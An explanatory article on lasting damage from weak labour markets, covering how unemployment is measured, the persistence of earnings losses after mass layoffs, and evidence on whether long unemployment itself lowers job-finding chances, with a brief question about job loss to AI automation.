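# Lasting damage from weak labour markets, and whether job loss to automation would be permanent

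## What slack, recovery and lasting damage mean

Lasting damage from a weak labour market is the loss of earnings and employment that remains after employers have gone back to hiring normally. Unemployment falls again after a recession, but it is less clear whether the people and places that did badly recover fully or carry part of the loss for a decade or for life. The same question arises about work that machines, and lately AI systems, take over. Would those jobs return, as most jobs lost in a recession do, and if not, what would happen to the people who held them?

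Economists use *scarring* to mean a person's lasting loss of earnings or employment caused by an earlier spell without work or a bad start to a career. *Hysteresis* is a lasting change in the employment of a place or a whole economy after a temporary shock. Both ideas depend on what counts as recovery, and the most familiar statistic, the unemployment rate, is an unreliable measure of that.

### Who counts as unemployed

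American figures come from a monthly survey of households. Under the rules in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week is employed. To be unemployed, a person must have had no job that week, have been available to start one, and have made at least one active effort to find one in the past four weeks, such as sending an application. People on temporary layoff who expect their employer to call them back also count. Looking through job advertisements does not qualify as an active effort. Everyone else aged 16 or over is outside the labour force, which takes in pensioners, students and parents at home, but also people who would like a job and have stopped looking. Three ratios follow:

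- unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed)
- employment rate = employed ÷ population aged 16 and over
- participation rate = (employed + unemployed) ÷ population aged 16 and over

The population here excludes the armed forces and people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* uses the invented example of Steve, who lost his job when an aircraft plant closed and has been contacting other businesses in town. Steve counts as unemployed. If he stopped looking for work for a month or so, he would no longer be in the labour force, a change economists call labour-force exit. The unemployment rate would then fall very slightly, while the employment rate would stay the same.

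If Steve instead keeps looking for 27 weeks, he joins the long-term unemployed. Their number tends to peak late. The recession that began in December 2007 ended in June 2009, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trend in Long-Term Unemployment and Characteristics of Workers Unemployed*, the long-term unemployment rate reached its record of 4.5 percent in April 2010, ten months into the recovery. News reports more often give the long-term unemployed as a share of all the unemployed, which can be high even when they are a small part of the labour force. In November 2026 that share was 28 percent, but the 1.9 million long-term unemployed made up only about 1.1 percent of the labour force.

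### Slack and the natural rate

Slack is labour that is available but unused because employers want fewer workers than are willing to work at current wages. Economists usually estimate it by subtracting the *natural rate* of unemployment from the actual rate. The natural rate, at which inflation is stable, is well above zero because some people are always between jobs and some have skills that no employer nearby wants. The Congressional Budget Office's *Noncyclical Rate of Unemployment (NROU)* describes it as unemployment from every source except swings in total demand, and projects it at about 4.2 percent for the end of 2036.

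Economists can't observe this rate directly, so they have to infer it from things they can observe, as the Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Non-Accelerating Inflation Rate of Unemployment (NAIRU)* explains. They have got it badly wrong. According to a Federal Reserve (2025) speech on the 1960s and 1970s, the central bank held on to a fixed estimate of 4 percent for too long, thought there was more slack than there was, and kept monetary policy too loose while inflation rose. Standard theory also treats the natural rate as independent of past slumps, but economists dispute whether a long slump can itself push the rate up. If it can, a return to the natural rate doesn't prove that the damage has healed.

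The natural rate depends on the distinction between cyclical and structural unemployment. Cyclical unemployment comes from weak total spending, and more spending eliminates it. Structural unemployment remains even when spending is adequate because, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Full Employment*, the available jobs do not match the skills or location of the people looking. A bricklayer is cyclically unemployed if nobody is building this year, but structurally unemployed if building has picked up 500 miles away. The two cases look much alike from the outside, and the bricklayer may not know which one applies.

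### A hundred adults

An invented population of 100 adults shows how unemployment can return to normal while fewer people work than before. At first, 60 have jobs, 3 are looking for work and 37 are outside the labour force. Then 3 people lose their jobs in a slump and start looking for new ones. The last two rows of the table show two alternative outcomes.

| | Employed | Unemployed | Outside the labour force | Unemployment rate | Employment rate |
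|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slump | 60 | 3 | 37 | 4.8% | 60% |
| In the slump | 57 | 6 | 37 | 9.5% | 57% |
| Ending A: three people find jobs | 60 | 3 | 37 | 4.8% | 60% |
| Ending B: three people stop looking | 57 | 3 | 40 | 5.0% | 57% |

Judged by the unemployment rate alone, both endings look like recoveries, but in ending B no more people are working than at the bottom of the slump. Ending B is plausible because people have less reason to look for work when businesses are not hiring, as the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Unemployment* points out.

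Foote, Fujita and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Maximum Employment*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's policy committee, give the identity behind the table:

employment rate = (1 − unemployment rate) × participation rate

In ending B, the employment rate is 0.95 × 60, or 57 percent. They still regard unemployment as the best single indicator of where the economy is in the business cycle. But participation usually recovers later than unemployment, so late in an expansion they would also look at the employment rate.

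Something close to ending B happened in the United States during 2026. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly release, *The Employment Situation* (2026), unemployment fell from 4.4 percent in February to 4.0 percent in November, but the employment rate was 59.3 percent in both months. The number of people with jobs rose by about 700,000, which only kept pace with the population, while the number outside the labour force grew by about a million.

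This is weak evidence of scarring, though. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Welcome to the new zero*, quotes economists who attribute the pattern to an ageing workforce and lower immigration, and the survey's other figures are consistent with ageing. If discouragement had been driving people out of the labour force, the number outside it who said they wanted a job should have risen. It fell from 6.0 million in March to 5.5 million in November. An employment rate can drop because people have given up looking for work or because they have retired, and only giving up is a sign of damage. Many comparisons therefore use the ages 25 to 54, where retirement has little effect.

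The employment rate appears to have fallen by 0.3 of a point in the year from November 2025, when the published rate was 59.6 percent, but this is an artefact of new population estimates. The estimates, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted in January 2026, have fewer men aged 25 to 54 and more women over 65. According to the Bureau's *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026), that change alone lowered the employment rate by half a point and left the unemployment rate unchanged.

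### Persistent and permanent

A persistent effect fades slowly, and a permanent one does not fade. The difference is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a share r of the damage survives from each year to the next. If the damage starts at D, then after t years it is D × r^t. It has halved when r^t = 0.5, so

half-life in years = ln(0.5) / ln(r)

Take a worker who earns $10,000 less than she would have in the first year after a layoff.

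| Share surviving each year (r) | Half-life | Left after ten years | Total loss if she never retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year | 0.1% ($10) | $20,000 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 years | 35% ($3,487) | $100,000 |
| 1 | none | 100% ($10,000) | no limit |

At r = 1 the damage never halves, and the formula fails because ln(1) is zero. The last column gives the total loss, D ÷ (1 − r), which can be very large even when the effect isn't permanent. At r = 0.9, the worker eventually loses ten times her first year's shortfall.

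Writers often say "permanent" when their data can only support "persistent". Equitable Growth's 2020 article *The long-term consequences of recessions for U.S. workers* applies the word to people who began their careers in the recession of 2007 to 2009, most of whom still had some thirty years of work ahead. If r were 0.97, about 74 percent of the damage would remain after ten years. Noise in earnings data would make that hard to distinguish from no fading at all. But the damage would have a half-life of 23 years, so much of it would fade within most careers.

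The opposite mistake is also possible, because damage may not fade at a constant rate. Suppose $4,000 of the worker's $10,000 loss is permanent and the other $6,000 halves each year. After one year her loss is $7,000, which is 30 percent smaller. Someone who assumed it would keep shrinking by 30 percent a year would predict a loss of about $280 in year ten, but the actual loss would be just over $4,000.

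Recovery can also start so late that a loss that fades slowly looks permanent. After the financial crisis of 2008, participation among Americans aged 25 to 54 kept falling long after the recession officially ended. According to Foote and colleagues, it began to recover in 2015 and came near its old level only in 2019. A researcher writing in 2014 could reasonably have called the loss permanent.

### A person, a cohort, a place, an economy

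Researchers look for damage in individuals, in the cohort that enters the labour market in a given year, in places, and in whole economies. They compare different things at each of these four levels, so a result from one does not necessarily apply to another.

Researchers estimate how a layoff affects a person by comparing *displaced workers*, who lost their jobs because their employer closed, cut back or abolished their position, with similar workers who kept theirs. The gap between the groups measures the loss to those laid off, but not the loss to the economy, because someone else may now hold the job that a displaced worker would otherwise have had. The comparison can also understate the harm. If a slump holds down everyone's pay, the gap leaves out the loss that both groups share.

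Comparisons of cohorts have the same weakness. The Equitable Growth article compares young entrants with older workers in the same labour market. A gap of three percentage points in their employment could mean that young entrants lost three points and older workers none, or that young entrants lost five and older workers two. Employers may even have given older workers jobs that would otherwise have gone to the young, with no change in total employment.

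A place's employment rate is an unreliable measure of lasting damage because people move. A town with 1,000 adults, 600 of them employed, has an employment rate of 60 percent. If 100 of the employed leave for jobs elsewhere, the rate falls to 56 percent, though nobody has lost work. If 100 of the jobless leave instead, the rate rises to 67 percent, and the town seems to have recovered even though those who left may still be jobless.

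National data measure total employment directly, but there is no identical economy that avoided the slump. Economists therefore have to compare actual employment with an estimate of what it would have been without the slump, and the measured damage depends heavily on that estimate. Even if the national employment rate recovers, some people who lost their jobs may still be out of work because others have filled the jobs.

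The meaning of "permanent" also depends on the level. For a person, it can mean at most the rest of a working life, and a cohort will have retired after forty-odd years. Damage to a place or an economy has no such time limit.

### Two routes to permanent job loss

In Ending B, the number of people at work fell from 60 out of a hundred to 57. That drop could last in two ways.

Demand for workers may recover without the workers returning. Employers want 60 people again, but the three who dropped out have lost skills, retired early, or kept applying for a while without hearing back because employers distrust a long gap in a work history. The loss therefore continues after the slump ends. It will probably end as these workers retire and school-leavers without their history take their places, unless something passes the harm on to the next generation.

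Alternatively, demand may never return. Employers want only 57 people at current wages because machines do the rest more cheaply, and the three would start work tomorrow if offered a job. Time does not help in this case, because each new cohort meets the same shortage of jobs. The usual remedies may also fail, because extra spending would go partly on the output of machines, and retraining helps only if it leads to a vacancy. Whether AI would have this effect depends on how fast employers find new work for people compared with how fast machines take over the old.

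In both cases, the unemployment rate would be 5 percent and the employment rate 57 percent. One case can also lead to the other. If machines took over a trade and new kinds of work took ten years to appear, demand would eventually return, but by then some of the people who lost the old jobs would have been out of work too long to get the new ones.

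## Lost earnings after a layoff

Lasting damage to individuals is easiest to measure in their pay, because governments track each person's earnings across employers for decades. Most Americans who lose a steady job in a mass layoff find another, but on average they earn less. Over the years, the shortfall adds up to far more than the wages they missed while looking for work.

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, estimate that there are about 9 million layoffs a quarter in the United States, and think that many, perhaps most, do little financial harm. Their main estimates of lost earnings are for men aged 50 or under who had worked at least three years for a firm with 50 or more employees. About a third of male workers in that age range in the industries they cover meet these conditions.

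### How to measure the loss

The earnings of similar workers who kept their jobs provide an estimate of what a laid-off worker would have earned without the layoff. A hypothetical machinist earned $40,000 before a layoff and earns $32,000 five years after it. Over the same period, the pay of comparable workers who stayed employed rose from $41,000 to $46,000. Her pay fell by $8,000 while theirs rose by $5,000, so the layoff cost her an estimated $13,000 a year, including the $5,000 rise she missed.

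Payroll records show that a worker left a firm but not why. She may have quit for a better job, or been sacked for poor work, in which case her pay might have suffered anyway. Researchers avoid this problem by studying mass layoffs, since most people who leave a firm while it sheds a third of its staff do so through no choice or fault of their own. Davis and von Wachter require the firm to shrink by 30 to 99 percent over two years, without a hiring spree just before or a rebound just after. They exclude firms that disappear from the records entirely because these may only have changed their identification numbers.

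They then fit an equation of a type that economists call an event study:

e(i,t) = α(i) + γ(t) + λ(t) × ē(i) + β × X(i,t) + Σ δ(k) × D(k,i,t) + u(i,t)

The left side is the earnings of worker i in year t, after inflation. The terms on the right are:

- α(i), a constant for each worker, which absorbs whatever raises or lowers his pay every year, such as schooling.
- γ(t), the effect of the calendar year on everybody's pay.
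- λ(t) × ē(i), which lets good and bad years affect high and low earners differently. Here ē(i) is the worker's average pay in the five years before the layoff year.
- β × X(i,t), an allowance for age.
- D(k,i,t), a switch that equals 1 in the worker's kth year counted from the layoff and 0 in all other years. The layoff year is k = 1, so for a man who lost his job in 1985 the switch for k = 5 is on only in 1989. For the comparison workers every switch stays at 0.
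- δ(k), the average gap in year k between the laid-off workers and the comparison group, after all these adjustments. This is the loss that the researchers want to know.
- u(i,t), everything else.

The sum runs from six years before the layoff to twenty years after it. δ(k) measures the effect of the layoff only if the two groups' earnings would otherwise have moved in parallel. The years before the layoff give a partial check on this assumption, because a gap long beforehand would suggest that the groups were already on different paths.

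### Pennsylvania in the 1980s

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) established the method. It used quarterly records from 1974 to 1986 for 5 percent of Pennsylvania's wage and salary workers. Everyone in the sample had worked for the same firm since at least 1974. Between 1980 and 1986, 9,568 of them left their firms and 14,028 stayed.

Workers who left in mass layoffs saw their earnings start to fall three years before the job ended, partly because temporary layoffs became more common. In the last quarter before the layoff, they earned about $1,000 less than expected, in 1987 dollars. Six years after it, they were still earning $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25 percent of their former earnings. Because earnings began falling so early, Jacobson and colleagues calculate that a researcher who had only one year of earlier pay for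 comparison would have underestimated the loss by nearly half.

They call the loss permanent because it barely shrank after the third year, but six years of data can't establish that. Davis and von Wachter cite later work by von Wachter, Song and Manchester, who tracked people across the country for twenty years after they were laid off in the early 1980s. The loss began at more than 30 percent of former earnings and was still 15 to 20 percent at the end. It does shrink, but a man laid off at 45 would reach retirement before it disappeared.

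Jacobson and colleagues also compared the laid-off workers with coworkers who had kept their jobs at the same shrinking firm. The estimated loss was about a fifth smaller, $1,200 a quarter instead of $1,500, because the coworkers' earnings had also fallen behind those of other Pennsylvanians.

### Whether slack makes a layoff worse

Pennsylvania had one of the worst labour markets in the country at the time, and the losses might have been smaller elsewhere. Davis and von Wachter tested this with Social Security records for layoffs from 1980 to 2005. They added up each group's losses over twenty years, discounting later losses at 5 percent a year, so $10,000 lost in the tenth year counts as about $6,400. They then divided the total by the men's former annual earnings.

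| National unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Share of all years, 1980–2005 | Loss in years of former earnings | Loss as a share of what the men would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 23% | 1.06 | 9.9% |
| 5.0–5.9% | 35% | 1.56 | 10.9% |
| 6.0–6.9% | 13% | 1.58 | 10.7% |
| 7.0–7.9% | 21% | 2.07 | 14.4% |
| 8% or more | 8% | 2.82 | 19.8% |

A layoff in a very slack market cost about twice as large a share of future earnings as one in a tight market. The gap was present in the first year, when men who lost their jobs in recessions earned 39 percent less than expected, against 25 percent for those who lost them in expansions. Both groups then recovered at roughly the same pace, so the men laid off in recessions never caught up. Once Davis and von Wachter accounted for the unemployment rate, whether the economy was officially in recession made no significant difference,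 which suggests that the larger losses came from slack itself rather than the downturn that caused it.

The bottom row of the table covers only about two years' worth of layoffs, all from the early 1980s, which weakens the result. The unemployment rate also accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in losses across the full set of years, and Davis and von Wachter had to extrapolate part of the twenty years for later layoffs.

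A change in who loses their jobs does not seem to explain why losses are larger in recessions. More long-serving workers are laid off in deep recessions, and they have more earnings to lose, but losses are also larger in recessions within groups. Men with at least six years in the job lost 1.8 years of earnings when laid off in expansions and 3.0 in recessions. Women lost 1.3 and 3.3 years, and men in their twenties lost 1.7 and 4.0. The difference was small only among men over 50.

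Labour market slack explains only part of the loss, though. Even workers laid off when unemployment was below 5 percent lost a year's pay. Jacobson and colleagues found that laid-off workers from the Pittsburgh area lost $700 a quarter more in the long run than those from around Philadelphia, where unemployment was much lower. But they estimated that if all of Pennsylvania had done as well as Philadelphia, the average long-term loss would have been only 30 percent smaller.

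### Why the new job pays less

A laid-off worker may earn less because the old employer paid everybody well and the new one does not. The worker may also have had skills that were useful only in the old job, or simply have been well suited to it. Some economists think of careers as ladders that people climb by moving whenever a better job comes up, so a layoff sends them back to a low rung. The next job may not last either.

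Losing industry-wide skills can't be the main cause of the lower earnings. In the Pennsylvania sample, people who found another manufacturing job in the same narrowly defined industry still earned 20 percent less than expected. Those who moved to a different manufacturing industry lost 18 percent, and those who left manufacturing lost 38 percent. Pay also didn't grow unusually fast after the layoff, as it might have if workers were rebuilding skills in a new firm.

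*Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) uses better data to separate the effect of lower wages from that of fewer hours, because employers in Washington State report hours as well as earnings. It follows 2,690 people who had held their jobs for at least six years before losing them in mass layoffs between 2008 and 2010. In the first year, nearly all the lost earnings came from lost hours. Five years on, most of these people had found plenty of work, but at lower pay. The group's earnings were still about 16 percent below those of the comparison group, and lower hourly wages accounted for about 70 percent of the shortfall.

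They split the fall in wages into three parts:

change in log wage = change in employer premium + change in match value + direct effect

The employer premium is how much more or less a firm pays than the norm for the same worker. Lachowska and colleagues estimated it from people who moved between firms, using 22.9 million yearly records. The match value is what is left of a person's pay with one employer after subtracting the person's usual level and the firm's premium. If a worker's skills normally bring $25 an hour, her firm pays everyone $2 extra, and she earns $30, her match is worth $3. The direct effect is the rest of the loss, including lost seniority and any stigma from the layoff.

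Lost premiums accounted for 17 percent of the fall in wages, lost matches for 57 percent and the direct effect for 26 percent. About 70 percent of the workers had moved to firms with premiums at least as high as before, but many of them still took large wage cuts. *The Firm's Role in Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses*, by Moore and Scott-Clayton, found a similar pattern in Ohio, where earnings were 22 percent lower after four years and lost premiums explained about a quarter of that loss.

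These results count against the simplest version of the ladder, in which the rungs are better- and worse-paying firms. Davis and von Wachter had already found another problem with it. They took a standard model in which laid-off workers restart on low rungs and set it to match American unemployment flows. The model's losses were less than a quarter as large as the real ones and hardly varied with the state of the economy. A ladder of better and worse matches between workers and firms would fit the Washington results, but "match" is partly a name for what the other terms fail to explain. It covers both a welder whose skills suit one plant's machines and a welder whose old boss happened to pay him generously.

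High-paying firms may still matter in slumps. Von Wachter (2020), in *Lost Generations*, attributes the long-term cost of layoffs in recessions to longer unemployment and fewer openings at high-wage employers. This fits poorly with the evidence from Washington, where the layoffs came in a severe slump but employer pay premiums explained only about a sixth of the wage loss. A difference in method does not seem to explain the discrepancy. Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining, who study German workers, put employer effects directly into the earnings equation, but when Lachowska and colleagues did the same with their own data, the premiums still explained little of the loss. The balance of causes may differ between countries.

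Repeated job loss is the best-documented of the remaining explanations. According to Davis and von Wachter, people who lose a steady job have less stable work for up to ten years afterwards. Those who go straight into another stable job in their old industry earn considerably more than the rest. This also creates a problem for the estimates.

### Who belongs in the comparison group

Studies usually compare laid-off workers with people who kept their jobs for years afterwards. Lachowska and colleagues, for example, selected comparison workers who stayed with one employer for seven more years. Krolikowski (2017), in *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers*, objects that this attributes all of a worker's later bad luck to the first layoff. People who escape a layoff this year may lose their jobs in three years' time, and the usual method excludes them from the comparison group.

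The estimated loss from a layoff depends on which workers the laid-off are compared with. Suppose every layoff permanently cuts a worker's pay by $2,000 a year, and half of all workers lose a job over the next ten years, whether or not they have lost one before. After ten years, the workers laid off at the start earn $3,000 a year less on average, $2,000 from the first layoff and $1,000 from later ones. Comparing them with workers who never lost a job puts the effect of the first layoff at $3,000, which is too high. Comparing them with everyone who kept their job in the first year, including those who lost one later, gives the correct $2,000, because that group's pay is also down by $1,000 on average. If the first layoff makes later ones more likely, the second comparison still counts that extra harm, as it should.

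The Cleveland Fed's *Measuring the True Impact of Job Loss on Future Earnings* (2017) describes Krolikowski's alternative comparison group, which includes anyone who did not lose a job in the year studied. In the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that follows American households, using this group reduced the estimated long-run earnings loss from 25 percent to as little as 5 percent.

The Social Security estimates are less exposed to this problem, since Davis and von Wachter require comparison workers to stay with the same employer for only three years. They report that when von Wachter, Song and Manchester added workers who had left firms without a mass layoff to the comparison group, the estimated loss fell by about a quarter, far less than Krolikowski's four-fifths. Von Wachter, Song and Manchester also compared everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including the people who stayed,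 with everyone at other firms. This avoids selecting individuals for having kept their jobs during the layoffs, and the estimated losses were much the same.

The disagreement is partly about which question to answer. Jacobson and colleagues deliberately measured the loss against a job that the worker could have kept indefinitely, and the stricter comparison is right for that purpose. Measured against what would have happened without this one layoff, the loss should be smaller. The difference between slack and tight years is more reliable than the headline figures because the estimates for both use the same kind of comparison group. The objection could explain that difference only if workers who keep their jobs through a recession are a more select group than those who keep them through a boom, which may be partly true.

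The average loss can also misrepresent what the typical worker loses. *Adjusters and Casualties* (2024), a study of German plant closures between 2000 and 2005, constructs a separate comparison for each worker and finds very uneven losses over five years. The most common outcome was a small loss, but some workers gained and others lost dramatically. In the American records that Davis and von Wachter discuss, however, the median loss was about as large as the average, and nobody has yet reconciled the two findings.

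### From workers to the whole economy

In 2014, Song and von Wachter tried to work out how much these individual losses add up to. Von Wachter's later article restates their calculation:

employment rate = employment rate of workers who were not displaced + δ × π

Here π is the share of the working-age population that has lost jobs, and δ is the average change in their employment rate, roughly minus 10 points. The estimated fall in the overall employment rate depends on how one counts lost jobs. The Displaced Worker Survey, which relies on people's own reports, gave 15 million for the recession of 2007 to 2009 and its aftermath. That is 7 percent of the population aged 16 and over, which implies a lasting fall of 0.7 points. Employers' reports of layoffs gave 40 million, which implies a fall of 1.7 points. The actual employment rate had dropped by 4.1 points by July 2011, so displaced workers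 could account for between 16 and 42 percent of the drop.

The fall in the employment rate seems to support the forecast, but scarring may not have caused it. *Long-Term Employment Effects from Job Losses during the COVID-19 Crisis* (von Wachter, 2021) checks the forecast against employment rates of 63 percent before the recession and 61 percent in early 2020. Ageing would have lowered the rate over those years even without scarring, and participation among people aged 25 to 54 had almost recovered by early 2020.

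The calculation also leaves out anyone who gets the job that a displaced worker would have had. It takes an effect measured on long-serving employees of larger firms and applies it to everyone who lost a job, including people who had worked in theirs for six months. Von Wachter acknowledges that this may overstate the damage. The result is better read as an upper estimate of what displaced workers add to the economy's losses.

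### Layoffs from 2023 to 2025

The latest American figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), published in August. Its January 2026 survey counted 7.4 million people displaced in the previous three years, up from 6.3 million in the survey two years earlier. Of the 7.4 million, 3.3 million had held their jobs for at least three years.

About two-thirds of those 3.3 million had new jobs by January 2026, almost the same share as two years before, but the share varied widely by age.

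| Age in January 2026 | Share with a new job |
|---|---|
| 25 to 54 | 72.9% |
| 55 to 64 | 57.3% |
| 65 and over | 38.6% |

The figures were much worse after the recession of 2007 to 2009. Davis and von Wachter report that by January 2010 only 49 percent of comparable workers had found new jobs.

Re-employment did not worsen, but people's pay in their new jobs did. Among people who lost a full-time job and found another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent in the previous survey. If those who did not report their pay resemble those who did, only about 800,000 of the 3.3 million were back in full-time work at their old pay or better.

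Some of that 13-point drop may be noise, because it comes from a small part of a household survey. Inflation also affects it, because the Bureau doesn't adjust pay for inflation and wages rose quickly from 2021 to 2023, which made it easier to match an old salary. The survey also has no comparison group, so someone who earns what she did three years ago counts as having lost nothing, although her former colleagues have probably had raises.

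The unemployment rate may be a poor guide to how slack the labour market is for people who have just lost a job, because it can stay low when employers lay off few people and also hire few. The Economic Policy Institute's *Hiring rebounded in August, but long-term unemployment continued to rise* (2026) describes such a market, in which workers have little chance to raise their pay by changing jobs. Laid-off workers have to look for work in the same market. Unemployment was 4.4 percent in February 2026, and Davis and von Wachter's results would suggest that this was a fairly good time to lose a job, but low hiring may have made it worse than the rate implies.

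## How long unemployment lowers the chance of a job

People who are laid off when few employers are hiring are more likely to be out of work for a long time, and people who have been out of work for a year find jobs less often than people who have been out for a month. *Duration Dependence in Finding a Job* (Lalive, Osikominu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Switzerland about 7 percent of jobseekers found work in their first month of unemployment, compared with 4.5 percent a month among those who had been looking for about a year.

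Long unemployment may itself make it harder to find a job, because skills fade, employers distrust a long gap, or people lose heart and apply for fewer jobs. Economists call this *duration dependence*. The other explanation is *selection*, meaning that people who find work easily leave unemployment first, so those who remain were harder to place from the start. If duration dependence is strong, a slump that keeps people out of work lowers their chances of a job even after it ends, but if selection explains everything, the slump only delays their return to work.

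### How the average can fall by itself

Suppose 1,000 people lose their jobs on the same day. Half have a 40 percent chance of finding work each month and the other half have a 10 percent chance, and these chances stay the same no matter how long they have been looking.

| Start of month | Still looking, 40 percent group | Still looking, 10 percent group | Average chance that month |
|---|---|---|---|
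| 1 | 500 | 500 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 108 | 365 | 16.9% |
| 7 | 23 | 266 | 12.4% |
| 13 | 1 | 141 | 10.2% |

The average chance of finding a job falls by more than half in a year, even though no individual's chance has changed. A thousand identical people whose chances each fell from 25 to 10 percent could produce the same last column. Figures on how quickly people leave unemployment therefore can't distinguish the two cases without further assumptions. Researchers need either an experiment or records of the same person's repeated attempts to find work.

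### Fictitious applicants

Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, avoided selection by using fictitious applicants. Between August 2011 and July 2012 they sent about 12,000 résumés to about 3,000 employers in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas, for jobs in sales, customer service and office administration. They described about a quarter of the applicants as employed and randomly assigned the rest a gap of 1 to 36 months since their last job. Applicants with long gaps were therefore as well qualified on paper as everyone else, and any difference in employers' responses came from the gap.

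About 7 percent of applicants who had been out of work for a month were asked to interview, compared with 4 percent of those who had been out for eight months. The rate stayed flat beyond eight months. For comparison, an earlier American experiment found that applicants with black-sounding names received about 33 percent fewer callbacks than those with white-sounding names.

Long unemployment reduced callbacks more where jobs were more plentiful. At the sample's average unemployment rate of 9.4 percent, callbacks fell clearly with time out of work, but they hardly fell where the rate was 2.5 percentage points higher.

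The worked example suggests why. If a slump halved both groups' monthly chances, to 20 and 5 percent, about 11 percent of the people still looking after a year would come from the group that normally finds work quickly, compared with under 1 percent in normal times. A long gap is therefore a weaker sign of a poor applicant in a slump, and employers who understand this will hold it against people less. Economists call it *screening* when employers use the gap to judge applicants.

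Other explanations fit the result less well. If employers preferred whoever had been out of work for the shortest time, the penalty should be larger in slack markets, where the long-term unemployed face more competitors. If skills faded at a steady rate, the penalty should be about the same in slack and tight markets.

### Why later experiments found less

*Determinants of Callbacks to Job Applications* (Farber, Silverman and von Wachter, 2016) found no relationship between callbacks and time out of work. Its fictitious applicants were college-educated women aged 35 to 58 applying for office jobs. The applicants in the earlier experiment were younger, with an average age of 27, and a recent gap may matter less when an employer can see a long work history.

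Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2018), in *Whom Do Employers Want?*, tested this explanation in 2017 with 8,488 résumés from women aged 22 to 61. They counted any positive response as a callback, including requests for more information.

| Weeks out of work | Callback rate, all ages | Callback rate, ages 22–23 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 11.8% | 12.1% |
| 12 | 12.3% | 10.8% |
| 24 | 11.9% | 14.4% |
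| 52 | 9.1% | 5.6% |

Across all ages, only the year-long gap reduced callbacks. If callbacks had fallen by the same proportion as in the first experiment, the overall rate would have dropped to roughly 7 or 8 percent by 24 weeks, and the sample was large enough to detect that. The youngest applicants showed no steady decline either, so age does not explain the difference in results, which Farber and colleagues call a puzzle.

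Education, sex and type of job don't explain it well either. Kroft and colleagues found similar penalties for applicants with and without a bachelor's degree, and clear penalties among women and in office administration. The state of the economy makes the puzzle harder, because unemployment in the eight cities of the 2017 experiment ranged from 2.5 to 5.3 percent, and the penalty should have been unusually large in such a tight market.

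Employers may have been less choosy in the later experiments. Farber, Silverman and von Wachter (2015) report in *Factors Determining Callbacks to Job Applications by the Unemployed* that employers who call back more people respond less to differences between them. In 2017, 8.2 percent of applicants received an interview request, compared with 4.7 percent in the first experiment (1.6 percent for office administration). But choosiness can't be the whole explanation, because within the first experiment the penalty for long unemployment was larger in cities where callbacks were more common.

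Jarosch and Pilossoph, whose 2019 model several of the later studies discuss, argue that most of the long-term unemployed applicants whom employers skip would have been turned down after an interview anyway. If so, even a large fall in callbacks keeps few people from getting jobs.

### Following real jobseekers

Sweden requires unemployed people on benefits to report every month which jobs they applied for and which interviews they attended. Cederlöf and Roman (2025), in *Duration Dependence and Job Search over the Spell*, used 2.4 million of these reports, from 2014 to 2019, to split the fall in people's chances into two parts:

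fall in the average chance from one month to the next = fall in the chances of the people looking in the first month + effect of easier-to-place people leaving

In the worked example, the average falls from 25 to 22 percent between the first month and the second. The first part is zero, and departures account for all three percentage points.

In the Swedish reports, the share of jobseekers who attended an interview fell from 21 percent in the second month to about 12 percent in the twelfth, or roughly 6 percent a month. When Cederlöf and Roman compared each person only with their own earlier results, the fall was less than 1 percent a month. They conclude that selection accounts for 86 to 90 percent of the decline. *The Nature of Long-Term Unemployment* (Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2023), an earlier Swedish study, looked at jobs instead of interviews and put selection's share at about 85 percent.

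Like the first American experiment, the Swedish reports show that time out of work lowers a person's chance of an interview more in tight markets. Over the first year of unemployment, that chance fell by about 9 percent where vacancies were plentiful and by 6 to 7 percent where they were scarce.

A month later, Zuchuat (2025), in *Estimating Duration Dependence in Job Search*, identified a problem with comparing each person with herself over time. A person's record stops when she finds a job, usually through an interview. Her last month in the data is therefore unusually likely to include an interview, so her chances seem to improve towards the end, which can hide a real decline. Zuchuat simulated jobseekers whose individual chances of leaving unemployment never changed, as in the worked example, and the method wrongly showed those chances rising.

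The Swedish estimate is probably less distorted than the simulated ones, because Cederlöf and Roman dropped the last two months of each spell of unemployment and Zuchuat's simulations kept them. The Swedish estimate may still understate the harm done by longer unemployment.

Time out of work plays a much larger role in the Swiss study, which Zuchuat also worked on. Lalive and colleagues digitised the search diaries that about 15,000 unemployed people kept for their job centres in 2012 and 2013, covering more than 600,000 applications. The typical person sent 11 applications in the first month and 8 a month after a year. The share of applications that led to an interview fell from 5 to 2.5 percent. About 1.5 percentage points of that fall remained after the researchers accounted for age, work history and other recorded characteristics.

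Lalive and colleagues could not rule out hidden differences between people using the diaries alone, so they fitted a model of how jobseekers apply and firms respond. In the model, duration dependence explains 61 percent of the fall in job finding and selection explains the other 39 percent. Of the 61 points, 35 come from people sending fewer applications and 26 from employers making fewer offers.

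The model assumes that people apply less because they correctly see their chances getting worse, but survey evidence suggests otherwise. In *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects*, Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa found that jobseekers are too optimistic about finding work, especially the long-term unemployed, and that they do not lower their expectations as they keep searching. They may still apply less for other reasons, such as running out of suitable vacancies. When Lalive and colleagues tried several alternative versions of the model, the share they attribute to duration dependence fell only slightly.

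The difference between the two countries may also be real. Cederlöf and Roman point out that unemployment averaged 4.7 percent in the Swiss sample period and 7.3 percent in their Swedish one, and longer unemployment seems to do more harm in tight labour markets. Swedish jobseekers also kept applying at much the same rate throughout their first year out of work.

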